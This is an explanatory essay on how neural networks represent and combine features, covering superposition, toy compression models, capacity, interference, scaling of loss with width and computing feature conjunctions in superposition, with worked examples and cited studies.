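# How neural networks learn to combine features across domains

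## What it means for a network to combine features

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. It turns an input such as an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, passes that list through a series of calculations called layers, and returns an output such as a label, the next word or a picture. A network combines features when its output depends on two or more properties of the input taken together. The interesting cases involve combinations that were absent from training. For example, a network that has learned to draw red circles and blue squares may or may not be able to draw a red square. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, which *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines informally as generalisation to unknown combinations of known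 concepts.

### Circles and squares

Suppose a network receives small images, each showing one coloured shape, and has to name the colour and the shape. The training distribution is the supply of images used for training, including how often each kind appears. After each batch of images, the training procedure computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each shift is called a gradient update, and training consists of thousands or millions of them. Each update is based only on the examples in its batch, so if no image shows a red square, no update directly rewards the network for handling one.

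Partway through the network, an image exists only as a list of numbers called activations. This list is the network's internal representation of the image, and the number of entries is the representation's width. Two numbers can locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three can locate a point in a room. Real networks use thousands, but much of the same geometry still applies.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being red or square. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that the more strongly the property is present, the further the point lies along that direction. It gives an example from lists of numbers that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if royalty and gender were directions that could be added and subtracted. Later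 work has raised doubts about how well this arithmetic holds. A strict definition has proved harder to give. The paper tentatively defines a feature as, roughly, a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote its own neuron.

A domain is a part of the data with its own vocabulary or statistics. Photographs, pencil drawings and written descriptions of coloured shapes are three domains, even when they all represent the same red circle.

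Two features co-occur when they appear in the same training example, and two facts co-occur when they appear in the same document. Even in a simple example, co-occurrence affects what a network has to learn. If the training images are all red circles or blue squares, the network can name every image correctly using a single two-way distinction for both colour and shape. If the training images also include blue circles, that distinction is no longer enough.

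### Sharing a narrow space

A network's width limits how many features can have a direction entirely to themselves. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which the world contains ten million features and a network of width 10,000 might represent ten of them or a million. If it represents a million, some of their directions must overlap. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than its representation has dimensions.

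Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature the network kept can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet, with all the arrows starting from one point. When the features were often present, the network kept only the two most important ones, with their arrows at right angles. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, with their arrows spread evenly like the spokes of a wheel.

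In the crowded arrangement, features' directions overlap, so one active feature affects the reading of another. This effect is called interference. An input with only one of the five features also produces a reading about three tenths as strong along each neighbouring arrow. The network can remove these weaker readings with a threshold as long as few features are present at once, but they add up when several are present.

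A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weaker evidence of superposition than it may seem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two arrows at right angles represent two features, and each arrow lines up with one neuron. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the arrows remain at right angles to each other.

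A representation can also lose a combination without crowding. A picture of a red circle beside a blue square contains red, blue, circle and square, and so does a picture of a blue circle beside a red square. If the representation simply adds the vectors for these four features, it will be the same for both pictures. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) present evidence that language models avoid it by multiplying the vector for each element with a marker of its role before adding the results. When they edited a model's representation of a sentence so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor, the model behaved as though it had been given the altered sentence. In one model, GPT-OSS, about 90% of such edits had the predicted effect across the tasks they tested.

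### Four kinds of combination

Writers on this subject use "combining" for at least four different things.

One way a network can combine features is by sharing, where a single feature serves two domains. For example, the same direction may respond to a red patch in a photograph and to the word "red" in a caption. The network may then be able to use what it has learned to do with redness in photographs when it processes text.

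Recombination pairs known features in a new way. The standard example is a red square, when the network's training images include red objects and squares but never both in the same image. Most controlled experiments with images test recombination.

A network can also transfer a structure from one domain to another, applying the same relation to different features. Suppose a network has learned that if one shape is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third. It might order musical notes by pitch in the same way, even though pitch doesn't resemble size.

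Chaining combines facts that a network learned separately. For example, one document states that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, and another that she was born in Warwickshire. To answer "Where was the author of *Middlemarch* born?", the network has to connect the two facts through George Eliot, whom the question does not name. This is called a two-hop question, and George Eliot is its bridge entity.

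Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A network may use the same direction for red in photographs and captions and still be unable to draw a red square. A network that can draw red squares may still fail on the *Middlemarch* question, which requires it to answer an unstated question first.

### Representing, computing and using

Claims that a network combines features also differ in strength. A network *represents* red and square if we can read each from its activations. It *computes* something from the two if a later quantity depends on whether both are present, such as a number that is high for red squares and low for red circles and blue squares. It *uses* the combination if its output reflects that quantity when the task requires it.

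A worked example by Shi and colleagues shows that a network can represent features without being able to compute with them. In a version adapted to colours and shapes, the network can store only one number. It adds one for red and subtracts one for square, so a positive value means red and a negative value means square. If each property appears independently in one input in a hundred, the network can recover either one with about 99% of the variance explained. But a red square gives zero, the same as an image with neither property. No later layer, however large, can separate the two cases, because it receives the same number in both. Since only one input in ten thousand is a red square, the failure adds little to the average error.

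CLIP, a widely used model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers of the same length and compares them, shows the gap between representing information and using it. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP computer-rendered scenes of coloured solids, each with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes only CLIP's activations as input, to identify the colour of a given object from eight possibilities. On colour-object pairings absent from the probe's training, it was right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. The activations for both images and captions therefore contained which colour belonged to which object, but comparing the two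 did not recover it. A simple linear adjustment to the caption side improved the matching considerably.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also built encoders that learned to recognise colours without attaching them to objects. The same kind of probe still scored 66% on images and 85% on text. A probe can therefore score fairly well, especially on captions, even when the encoder hasn't attached colours to objects, so the useful measure is how far a score exceeds the control's.

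*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a related gap in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where probes on the middle layers identified the correct answer more often than the model did.

Whether information is in a usable format depends on what one assumes will read it, as *Use and usability* (2026) points out, and a probe may read it better or worse than the network's own next layer. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result that suitable random networks, without any training, already contain readable traces of every pairwise conjunction of their inputs. A probe can therefore find "red and square" in the activations of a network that does nothing with it. To check whether a network uses the information, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the usual test, which is to remove or alter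 the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

### What counts as a new capability

Testing a network on held-out combinations is a stricter test of whether it has learned to combine features than measuring its average loss or its accuracy on familiar combinations. The experimenter keeps a combination of known features out of training, then asks the network for it. For chaining, the equivalent is a question that requires two facts that never appear in the same document. Falling average loss is poor evidence because the loss also falls when the network gets better at what is already common. Correct answers on familiar combinations are little better, because the network may have memorized them.

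In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) based their definition of a capability on this idea. A network has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class of images seen in training, it can produce the unseen class that differs only in that concept. They trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then requested small blue ones. At first the generators produced images close to one of the training classes. After about 6,000 gradient updates, the researchers could get small blue circles by strengthening the "blue" component inside the network or by exaggerating the colour in the request. An ordinary request began to work only after about 8,000 updates, and in some of the five runs it never worked. The network could therefore compute the combination before it did so on an ordinary request, and neither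 the loss curve nor the accuracy curve showed when it gained that ability.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports drops in accuracy of 27 to 95% when networks are tested on combinations absent from their training data. Even a network with orderly representations can fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues recall an experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it appeared as the object. One explanation they offer is that a network may develop orderly, composable representations only for the combinations in its training data.

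The test also requires knowing what was in the training data, and outsiders rarely know this for large commercial models. For this reason, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained image generators from scratch in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026). They made sure that every colour and every shape appeared in at least one training image, because otherwise a network might fail on red squares only because it had never seen a square.

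### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

As language models grow, their training loss falls smoothly and fairly predictably, but particular abilities are often absent at one size and present at the next. Two networks of the same size can also differ. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. On several tasks, the results formed two clusters, separating networks that had learned the ability from those that had not. They argue that growth gradually changes the odds of a network landing in the better cluster, though any single series of models may appear to jump. The two clusters remained when they measured continuous loss, although sceptics had attributed such jumps to scoring rules that give no credit for partial success.

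*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains during training to the point at which a model learns which earlier words to draw on for the task. The evidence comes from small models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights.

A network may fail to combine two features because it lacks room to represent both. The network that stored red and square as opposite values of one number lost every red square, and no later layer could recover it. A second number would have allowed each property its own direction. But lack of room was only part of the problem, since a different code, adding one for red and two for square, would have kept all four cases distinct in a single number. Extra room also doesn't ensure that a network learns to use it. When Sethi and colleagues replaced a generator of about 22 million weights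 with one of about 306 million, it did better on average at drawing numbers of objects outside the training range (72% against 53%) and at unfamiliar positions (43% against 30%), but no better at unfamiliar sizes or angles. Even the gains are uncertain, because results varied widely between seeds. These experiments tested single properties beyond their training range, not recombination, but they show that a larger network need not improve in every respect.

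A network may fail to combine features because it lacks the right data. Sethi and colleagues found that spreading a fixed number of images over more pairs of colour and shape raised accuracy on the held-out pairs, but adding more images of the same pairs brought no consistent gain.

A network may also fail to combine features because of how its training went. In Park and colleagues' five runs, the architecture and the three kinds of circle used for training were the same, but only some runs learned to answer an ordinary request for the fourth kind. Too little width or too few images is unlikely to explain the failures, since the successful runs had no more of either. It is just as easy to blame the network's size or training when the data is at fault. A network that has seen only red circles and blue squares has no reason to tell colour from shape, and widening it or training it for longer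 does not give it one.

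## How many features a representation can hold

Lack of room is the easiest cause of failure to study by itself, because an experimenter can change the width while keeping the data fixed. Most of the mathematical work on this problem starts from the small compressing network of Elhage and colleagues. In the basic form of this model, the features are independent, so the presence of one gives no information about the others.

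### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in photographs or text, so Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero if the feature is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 if it is present. They also set the sparsity, which is how often each feature is absent. At 90% sparsity, each feature is absent from nine inputs in ten.

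The network has a table of weights, W, with one column for each feature. Column i is that feature's arrow, wᵢ, a list of m numbers, where m is the width and is smaller than n. The network scales each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results, which gives the internal representation Wx. To read feature i back, it takes the dot product of wᵢ with this representation, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. It then adds an adjustable constant bᵢ, the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. In one line, the restored list is

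x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.

The dot product of two arrows of length 1 measures their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for a feature is its own strength plus interference from every other feature, which equals that other feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between the two.

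Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A network that sorts dogs by breed, for example, may gain a great deal from detecting floppy ears and very little from many other features.

### Why rare features can share dimensions

Without the ReLU, the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues show that its loss behaves like

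Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a full-length arrow, and the second rises as arrows overlap. The best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest.

The ReLU changes this balance when features are rare. In the five-spoked arrangement, a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. When only one feature is present, at full strength, these overlaps are the readings of the other four. The ReLU removes the negative readings without affecting the correct one. A negative bias can remove the small positive readings, but it also weakens the correct one, so the network compensates with longer arrows. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the other four.

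The same settings fail when two features occur together. Two neighbours at full strength both come out at about 1.45. The error is worse for two features 144 degrees apart, because both come out as zero and the absent feature between them comes out at 0.45. If those two features were red and square, the output would show a weak signal for some third property and none for either of them.

Collisions matter less when they are rare. If each of the five features is present in 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one of them and only about 2% contain two or more, so the network gains more from representing all five than it loses in collisions. Collisions are frequent when features are common, which is why the network kept only two features in that case. Elhage and colleagues also found an intermediate arrangement at 80% sparsity, where the network kept four features as two opposed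 pairs and dropped the fifth. Like the one-number code for red and square, an opposed pair fails only when both features are present, which here happens in 4% of inputs.

The switch from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features gradually rarer. At first the pentagon bent as the other arrows moved into the space around the rare one. Once that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two opposed pairs, with no arrow for the rare feature. Training did not reliably find the best arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

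### Dividing a limited width

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of the width each feature receives. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. The result lies between 0 and 1, and represents a fraction of a dimension.

For arrows of length 1, the top of the fraction is 1. If a feature is at right angles to all the others, its sum contains only its own 1, so its capacity is 1. In an opposed pair, the partner adds (−1)² = 1 to the sum, so the capacity is 1/2. In the pentagon, the two neighbours add 0.31² each and the two more distant features add 0.81² each, which brings the sum to 2.5 and the capacity to 2/5. Five features with 2/5 of a dimension each use up the two dimensions available. In any arrangement, the capacities add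 up to at most the width.

Shi and colleagues point out that capacity describes only the geometry. A feature in an opposed pair has a capacity of 1/2 whether its partner is present in 1% of inputs or in 50%, but the network recovers the feature much more reliably when the figure is 1%.

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. If a little extra capacity would reduce the loss more for red than for square, moving some from square to red lowers the total loss. At the best allocation no such move helps, so extra capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its rate is still above λ when it has one, and no capacity if its rate is below λ when it has none.

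Sharing a dimension also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If returns increase instead, concentrating capacity works better, and every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that must output a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, where the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no feature shares a dimension. Above 3, a feature gets part of a dimension if its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. A feature that is zero in most inputs and takes one of two opposite values in a fraction p of them has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it can share a dimension only if it is present in fewer than a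 third of inputs. If it is present in 5% of inputs, its kurtosis is 20, and it shares a dimension if its importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ.

To see what extra width does, suppose there are three features, each present in 5% of inputs, two with an importance of 1 and one with an importance of 0.15. With one dimension, the formula gives half the dimension to each important feature and nothing to the third. With a second dimension, λ falls from about 1.8 to 1.0, the important features get about 0.98 each, and the third gets the remaining 0.05. Most of the added dimension therefore goes to features the network already represented, though a previously ignored feature also gains a small share. This matters when tasks compete for the same width.

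The calculation assumes independent features and gives the best allocation, which training may not reach. The pattern also varies with the data. When Elhage and colleagues made many features equally important and equally rare, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned.

### Overlap in a wide representation

A language model's representation space may have thousands of dimensions. In a space that large, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes five arrows in a plane a poor guide to such a model.

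To see why, suppose two arrows of length 1 point in random directions in m dimensions, and the axes are turned so that the first arrow lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second arrow. Because the second arrow has length 1, the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1. It is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square has the same average, 1/m. The mean squared overlap is therefore 1/m, and a typical overlap has a size of about 1/√m.

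Suppose k other features are present at full strength while the network reads one feature. Some of their overlaps with that feature are positive and some are negative, so the overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error in the reading is √(k/m).

| | Width 768 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap | 0.0013 | 0.00012 |
| Typical size of an overlap | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Typical error with 20 other features present | 0.16 | 0.05 |
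| Typical error with 100 other features present | 0.36 | 0.11 |

For a given level of error, the number of features that can be present together grows in proportion to the width. With a typical error of 0.25, 48 other features can be present at width 768 and 512 at width 8,192.

Carefully placed directions can have only slightly less overlap, on average, than random ones. For n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − m)/m on the total squared overlap, which the pentagon meets exactly. For 50,000 features at width 768, the limit averages 0.00128 per pair, compared with 0.00130 for random arrows. Training can still affect which features overlap, and the best choice depends on which ones occur together.

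Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its width if some small overlap is acceptable, so a wide network could store very many features. But the network also has to recover features from their mixtures, and sums of directions can be ambiguous even when every pair is well separated.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by representing red, green and blue as three arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). If at most two of the three primaries are present at once, every colour lands on a different point.

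Ivanitskiy and colleagues then prove that, when features are either present or absent, the ReLU network with suitable arrows and biases can identify exactly which features are present in almost all random sets of up to about m/log n features, ignoring constant factors. If it has to succeed on every possible set, the limit is only about √m in the arrangements they analyse. For a fixed number of features, increasing the width from 768 to 8,192 raises the first limit almost elevenfold and the second about threefold. A network could therefore handle nearly all sets correctly and still fail on particular ones, with little effect on its average loss.

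### From overlap to loss

The 1/m rule may explain why loss falls smoothly as language models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first tested this idea in a version of the toy model where some features were much more common than others. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They controlled how many features the network kept by adding a small adjustment to each training update that either shrank the arrows or held them near length 1.

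When weight decay shrank the feature vectors, the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, starting with the most common, and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. The loss then comes from the dropped features, so the benefit of adding dimensions depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. With α at 1.2, doubling m would lower the loss by only about 13%.

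In strong superposition, every feature is represented by a vector, and the loss comes mainly from overlap between these vectors. The squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues tested three very different patterns of feature frequency and found exponents between 0.89 and 1.01, where the theory predicts 1. When a few features are far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), the loss falls faster than 1/m.

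They then studied four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated tokens, the words and pieces of words in a model's vocabulary, as the features. They took each token's arrow from the language model head, the final table of weights that converts the internal representation into a score for each token that could come next. The vocabularies were much larger than the widths, yet every token's arrow was well above zero in length, which suggests strong superposition. The mean squared overlaps roughly followed 1/m, where m is the width, with considerable scatter.

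To compare losses, Liu and colleagues ran the models on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀

Here L₀ is the loss that would remain at any width, partly because language is never fully predictable. It had a separate value for each combination of model family and text dataset, while C and a were the same for all of them. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss. Published results for another model family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

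These exponents are close to 1, but Shi and colleagues object that the match does not show why the loss falls. The overlap measurements come from the output layer and do not cover the rest of the network. This is a serious gap, because the wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in those layers adds its own loss, and that they do not know how that loss changes with depth. Their explanation works if this added loss shrinks at a similar rate.

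Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, which average out as the network widens. That theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, but Liu and colleagues consider it relevant mainly to networks with more weights than the task needs. The overlap measurements don't show which mechanism is responsible, since random arrows would show the same 1/m pattern.

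Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in the toy model and found that networks of the same width had a lower loss when superposition was stronger. They did not run the equivalent experiment on language models.

Even if interference explains the falling loss, a curve proportional to 1/m is smooth, so it gives no particular width at which a network should begin to draw red squares or name the birthplace of the author of *Middlemarch*. A gradual fall in interference could still produce a fairly sharp gain on a task that needs many correct readings. If a task needs ten independent readings, raising the accuracy of each from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting all ten right from 35% to 90%. But the curve does not show which tasks are like this, or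 whether the network has learned to perform them. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in abilities such as reasoning. Extra width can make the readings of red and square more accurate, but the network still has to compute something from them.

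## How many combinations a network can compute

A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, such as red and square. To store one more feature, a network needs one more direction, which can overlap with the others. It needs a further calculation to detect whether two features are both present, and the number of possible calculations grows with the square of the number of features.

A weighted sum can't compute whether red and square are both present. Let a be 1 if red is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b be the same for square. For any weighted sum of a and b plus a constant, the results for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the results for "red only" and "square only". But the correct answers add up to 1 for "both" and "neither", and to 0 for the other two. A single neuron with a ReLU can compute the correct answers, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both features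 are present and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons, but a network can compute all the pairs with far fewer if most features are absent from most inputs.

### Sharing neurons among pairs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer in which each neuron reads a random selection of features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1. The neuron is active whenever at least two of its features are present. The next layer checks whether an input contains both red and square by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

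Suppose there are 1,000 features and 20,000 neurons, and each neuron has a one in ten chance of reading any given feature. About 200 neurons then read both red and square. When only red and square are present, all 200 output 1, so their average is 1. If the input is red and large but not square, about 20 of the 200 also read "large" and output 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. Each further feature adds another 0.1, so an input with red and five features other than square gives 0.5, halfway to the value for red and square. The method therefore depends on few features being present at once.

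Sparser connections reduce this error. Halving the chance of a connection halves the false reading, but it also leaves a quarter as many neurons for each pair, so the layer needs four times as many neurons to get back to 200 per pair. The number of neurons therefore grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error allowed. The number of features matters much less. With 10,000 features and the same 20,000 neurons, the typical errors would be the same, although there would be almost 50 million pairs.

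The more pairs there are, the more likely it is that some pair's neurons happen to share too many other features. The proof by Hänni and colleagues rules this out for every pair by multiplying the width by the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, this factor is about 25 billion, as Shi and colleagues point out, so the guarantee is of little use for networks of practical size. If the incoming features already overlap, the neurons receive only approximate values, and the width also grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

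Errors can build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues add layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1 before the next calculation. This lets a deep network carry out a long series of logical steps on almost all sufficiently sparse inputs. Its width grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of features handled at each step. They note that small changes to the activations of the language model GPT-2 often leave its output almost unchanged, which is weak evidence of similar correction.

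### Computing any chosen list of pairs

Hänni and colleagues' layer always computes every pair. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a network that must be able to compute any list of M pairs, in any order, with a suitable choice of weights. They use a counting argument to prove a lower limit on the network's size.

A network whose weights take up B bits has at most 2^B different settings. To handle every possible list of pairs without mistakes, it needs a different setting for each list, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists. If each list contains all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, the lists differ only in their order, and distinguishing them takes at least about 8.7 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 1.1 million weights, or one square table with about 1,045 rows and columns.

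Storing the answers takes much less room. If only a few of the M results can be true at once, their directions fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log M. Ignoring constant factors, the requirements are:

| Task | Width | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Store which of M results are true | log M | |
| Compute any chosen list of M pairs, lower limit | √(M log M) | M log M bits |
| Compute any chosen list of M pairs, explicit construction | √M × log M | M log² M |

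Storing a hundred times as many combinations takes only a fixed number of extra dimensions, but computing them takes somewhat more than ten times the neurons and somewhat more than a hundred times the weights. Doubling a network's width allows nearly four times as many combinations, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

Making the features rarer does not remove the lower limit, which holds even when only two features are present at a time. The limit also applies to networks that make mistakes, as long as they are right on more than half of the test inputs. Shi and colleagues note that each test input contains one of the pairs on the list. Without that condition, a network that always answered "absent" could score well, because most random pairs would not be on a short list.

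Adler and Shavit turn the limit on bits into a limit on neurons by assuming a fixed number of layers and bits per weight. Their explicit construction makes no errors, but its basic form allows only two features to be present at once. Allowing v features multiplies the width by about v2^v log m, where m is the number of input features. When v is 10, v2^v alone is 10,240.

The limit does not apply to a network built for one fixed task. This is why Hänni and colleagues' layer can use fewer neurons than the table seems to allow. It computes the same pairs every time, and the weights that read the neurons store which answer belongs to which pair. Adler and Shavit also acknowledge that their limit may be too strict for tasks where the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

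### Feature channel coding

Adler and Shavit's construction assigns a set of neurons to each pair on the list. If red and square are a pair, both have positive weights on the same neurons, and each of those neurons computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The next layer averages their outputs. Sets for different pairs can overlap, since a few stray signals barely change the average. This works well when each feature belongs to only a few pairs. A feature in hundreds of pairs would need weights on too many neurons, so for such features the construction uses a method closer to Hänni and colleagues'.

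Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, called this scheme feature channel coding and looked for it in small trained networks. One network had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output, and was trained to output "true" if both inputs in any of eight pairs were present. After training it, they separated the neurons that counted towards "true" from those that counted against it. In the first group, the two inputs in each pair had almost identical weights.

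Inputs 3 and 11, for example, were a pair and shared positive weights on six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs and had only two of these neurons in common, so they produced a weak false signal when they appeared together. Another neuron with a negative output weight cancelled this signal. With enough training data, Adler and colleagues could recover almost all the pairs from the first table of weights alone by matching each input to the one with the most similar pattern of weight sizes.

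The network had twice as many neurons as pairs, enough for each pair to have its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes instead because there are many more of them.

They then tested how many combinations would fit, using groups of four inputs instead of pairs. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and errors began to accumulate when the number of groups reached about the number of neurons. A rough count of the positive weights explains this limit. In a network with 32 neurons, about 16 count towards "true", and each has positive weights on about half of the 32 inputs, which gives 256 positive weights in total. Each group uses four of these weights on every neuron in its code, so 32 groups can have about two neurons each. When the average fell below about two neurons per group, accuracy declined, and the networks did not find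 another method.

These results support feature channel coding as a description of small networks, but they don't show that trained networks are as efficient as the mathematical construction. The networks with groups of four inputs began to fail at about one combination per neuron, whereas the construction can compute many more combinations than it has neurons. Adler and colleagues note that networks handled far more groups when each contained only two inputs.

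### What gradient descent finds

In an early example of shared computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. One way to do this is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. When features were rare, the trained network shared neurons among them. But each absolute value depends on only one feature, so the experiment did not test whether a network can combine features.

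Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task itself. The usual setup had 100 features, three of them present at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairs. The networks learned the task, but with a different solution from Hänni and colleagues'. Every neuron read every feature with a weight close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest.

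For red and square, this divides the neurons into four groups. Group A has the positive weight on both features, group C has the negative weight on both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, the neurons in each group output:

| Input | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
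| Square only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and square | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other features add noise, which the next layer reduces by averaging over all 1,000 neurons. Newgas estimates that this dense arrangement gives smaller errors than the sparse one when few features are present, though this estimate uses approximations.

The second layer, or readout, may do most of the computation that distinguishes pairs of features. When Newgas kept the first layer's random starting weights and trained only the second layer, a similar pattern appeared in the second layer. Training the first layer as well improved the loss by only a constant factor. The second layer had about ten million weights for 100 features, so the experiment limited the number of neurons but hardly limited the number of weights.

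With ten or more features present at a time, the solution began to fail, especially in networks with no more neurons than features. Some of these networks output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features. That gives 0.4 for red alone and 0.8 for a red square, a compromise that does not detect the combination.

Another apparent success turned out to have a different explanation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. They called this compressed computation and suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because it seemed to depend less on sparsity.

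The network placed its inputs along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A second path carried this representation around the neurons and added it to the output. Interference added small amounts of the other inputs to each output. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) that this was equivalent to adding a mixture of the inputs to the correct answers. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. The network had apparently gained by fitting the mixture, not by computing 100 separate functions with 50 neurons. Shi and colleagues caution that these were single training runs and that the full mechanism remains unclear.

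A follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), removed the mixture and changed the loss. The network still handled half the inputs and ignored the rest when trained on the usual squared error. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 inputs, but its outputs were about a fifth too small.

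The power to which the loss raises errors can change which solution is best. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half the inputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on every input. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.64 for the second, so ignoring half the inputs is better. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.5 and about 0.41, so spreading the error across all inputs is better.

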